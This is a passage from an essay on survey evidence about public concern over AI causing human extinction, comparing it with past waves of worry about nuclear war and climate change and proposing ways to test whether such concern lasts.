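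Even that result wouldn't prove the fear is a bias, because human extinction has no record of deaths to compare it with, as bicycles and smoking do. Slovic also thought laypeople had good reasons to care about things that death counts leave out, such as whether a hazard could become a catastrophe or whether people had chosen to accept it. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation either, since AI researchers also gave extinction or a similar outcome a median probability of 5%, although only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

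A sceptic can't argue with full force both that hardly anyone is seriously worried about extinction and that a bias explains public fear of it. If the first claim is true, there is little fear to explain.

### When more people mention it

A rise in unprompted mention also does not prove that concern has become deep or lasting. The share of Americans who name AI as a cause of extinction in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys has risen to 34%, and questions about people's worries about AI may show a rise too if researchers repeat them after the warnings of September 2026. Such a rise can fade quickly, as happened with concern about nuclear war.

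By September 1963, less than a year after the missile crisis, only 3% of Americans named Cuba as the country's most important problem. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its missiles, so people had much less to worry about, and the low percentage doesn't mean their earlier concern was shallow.

The film *The Day After* is a better test, because it drew attention to nuclear war without changing the danger. About 100 million people watched it on American television in November 1983. According to Fiske, people thought more about nuclear war afterwards, even if they hadn't seen the film, probably because of the news coverage. The effect faded after several weeks. Multiple studies found no change in people's views on arms control or defence spending, or in how likely they thought nuclear war was.

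That autumn, the astronomer Carl Sagan was also campaigning to warn the public of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet. Powell reports that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982, and that neither the film nor Sagan's campaign seems to have revived it. A survey that counted mentions of nuclear war in December 1983 might have given the impression that it had grown.

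More attention can also bring more scepticism. In free-association studies, researchers give people a phrase such as "global warming" and ask for the first thought or image that comes to mind. Smith and Leiserowitz (2012), in *The Rise of Global Warming Skepticism*, used this method in four nationally representative American surveys between 2002 and 2010. They found a large increase in "naysayer" associations, in which people had the subject in mind but expressed extreme scepticism about climate change.

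The same could happen with AI. One researcher in the London survey, for example, mentioned Skynet only to dismiss it. Fiske notes that drawing attention to an issue generally strengthens whatever reaction people already have, so a period of warnings could make worried people more worried and sceptics more dismissive. Coders would need to count dismissals separately to see this.

To test whether the rise outlasts the news that caused it, researchers could wait for several months with little such news, then ask the people who mentioned extinction in autumn 2026 the same open question. They could also ask whether those people would accept real sacrifices to reduce the danger, such as slower progress in medicine. If most still mentioned extinction and would accept such sacrifices, that would be far better evidence of deep concern than the original rise.
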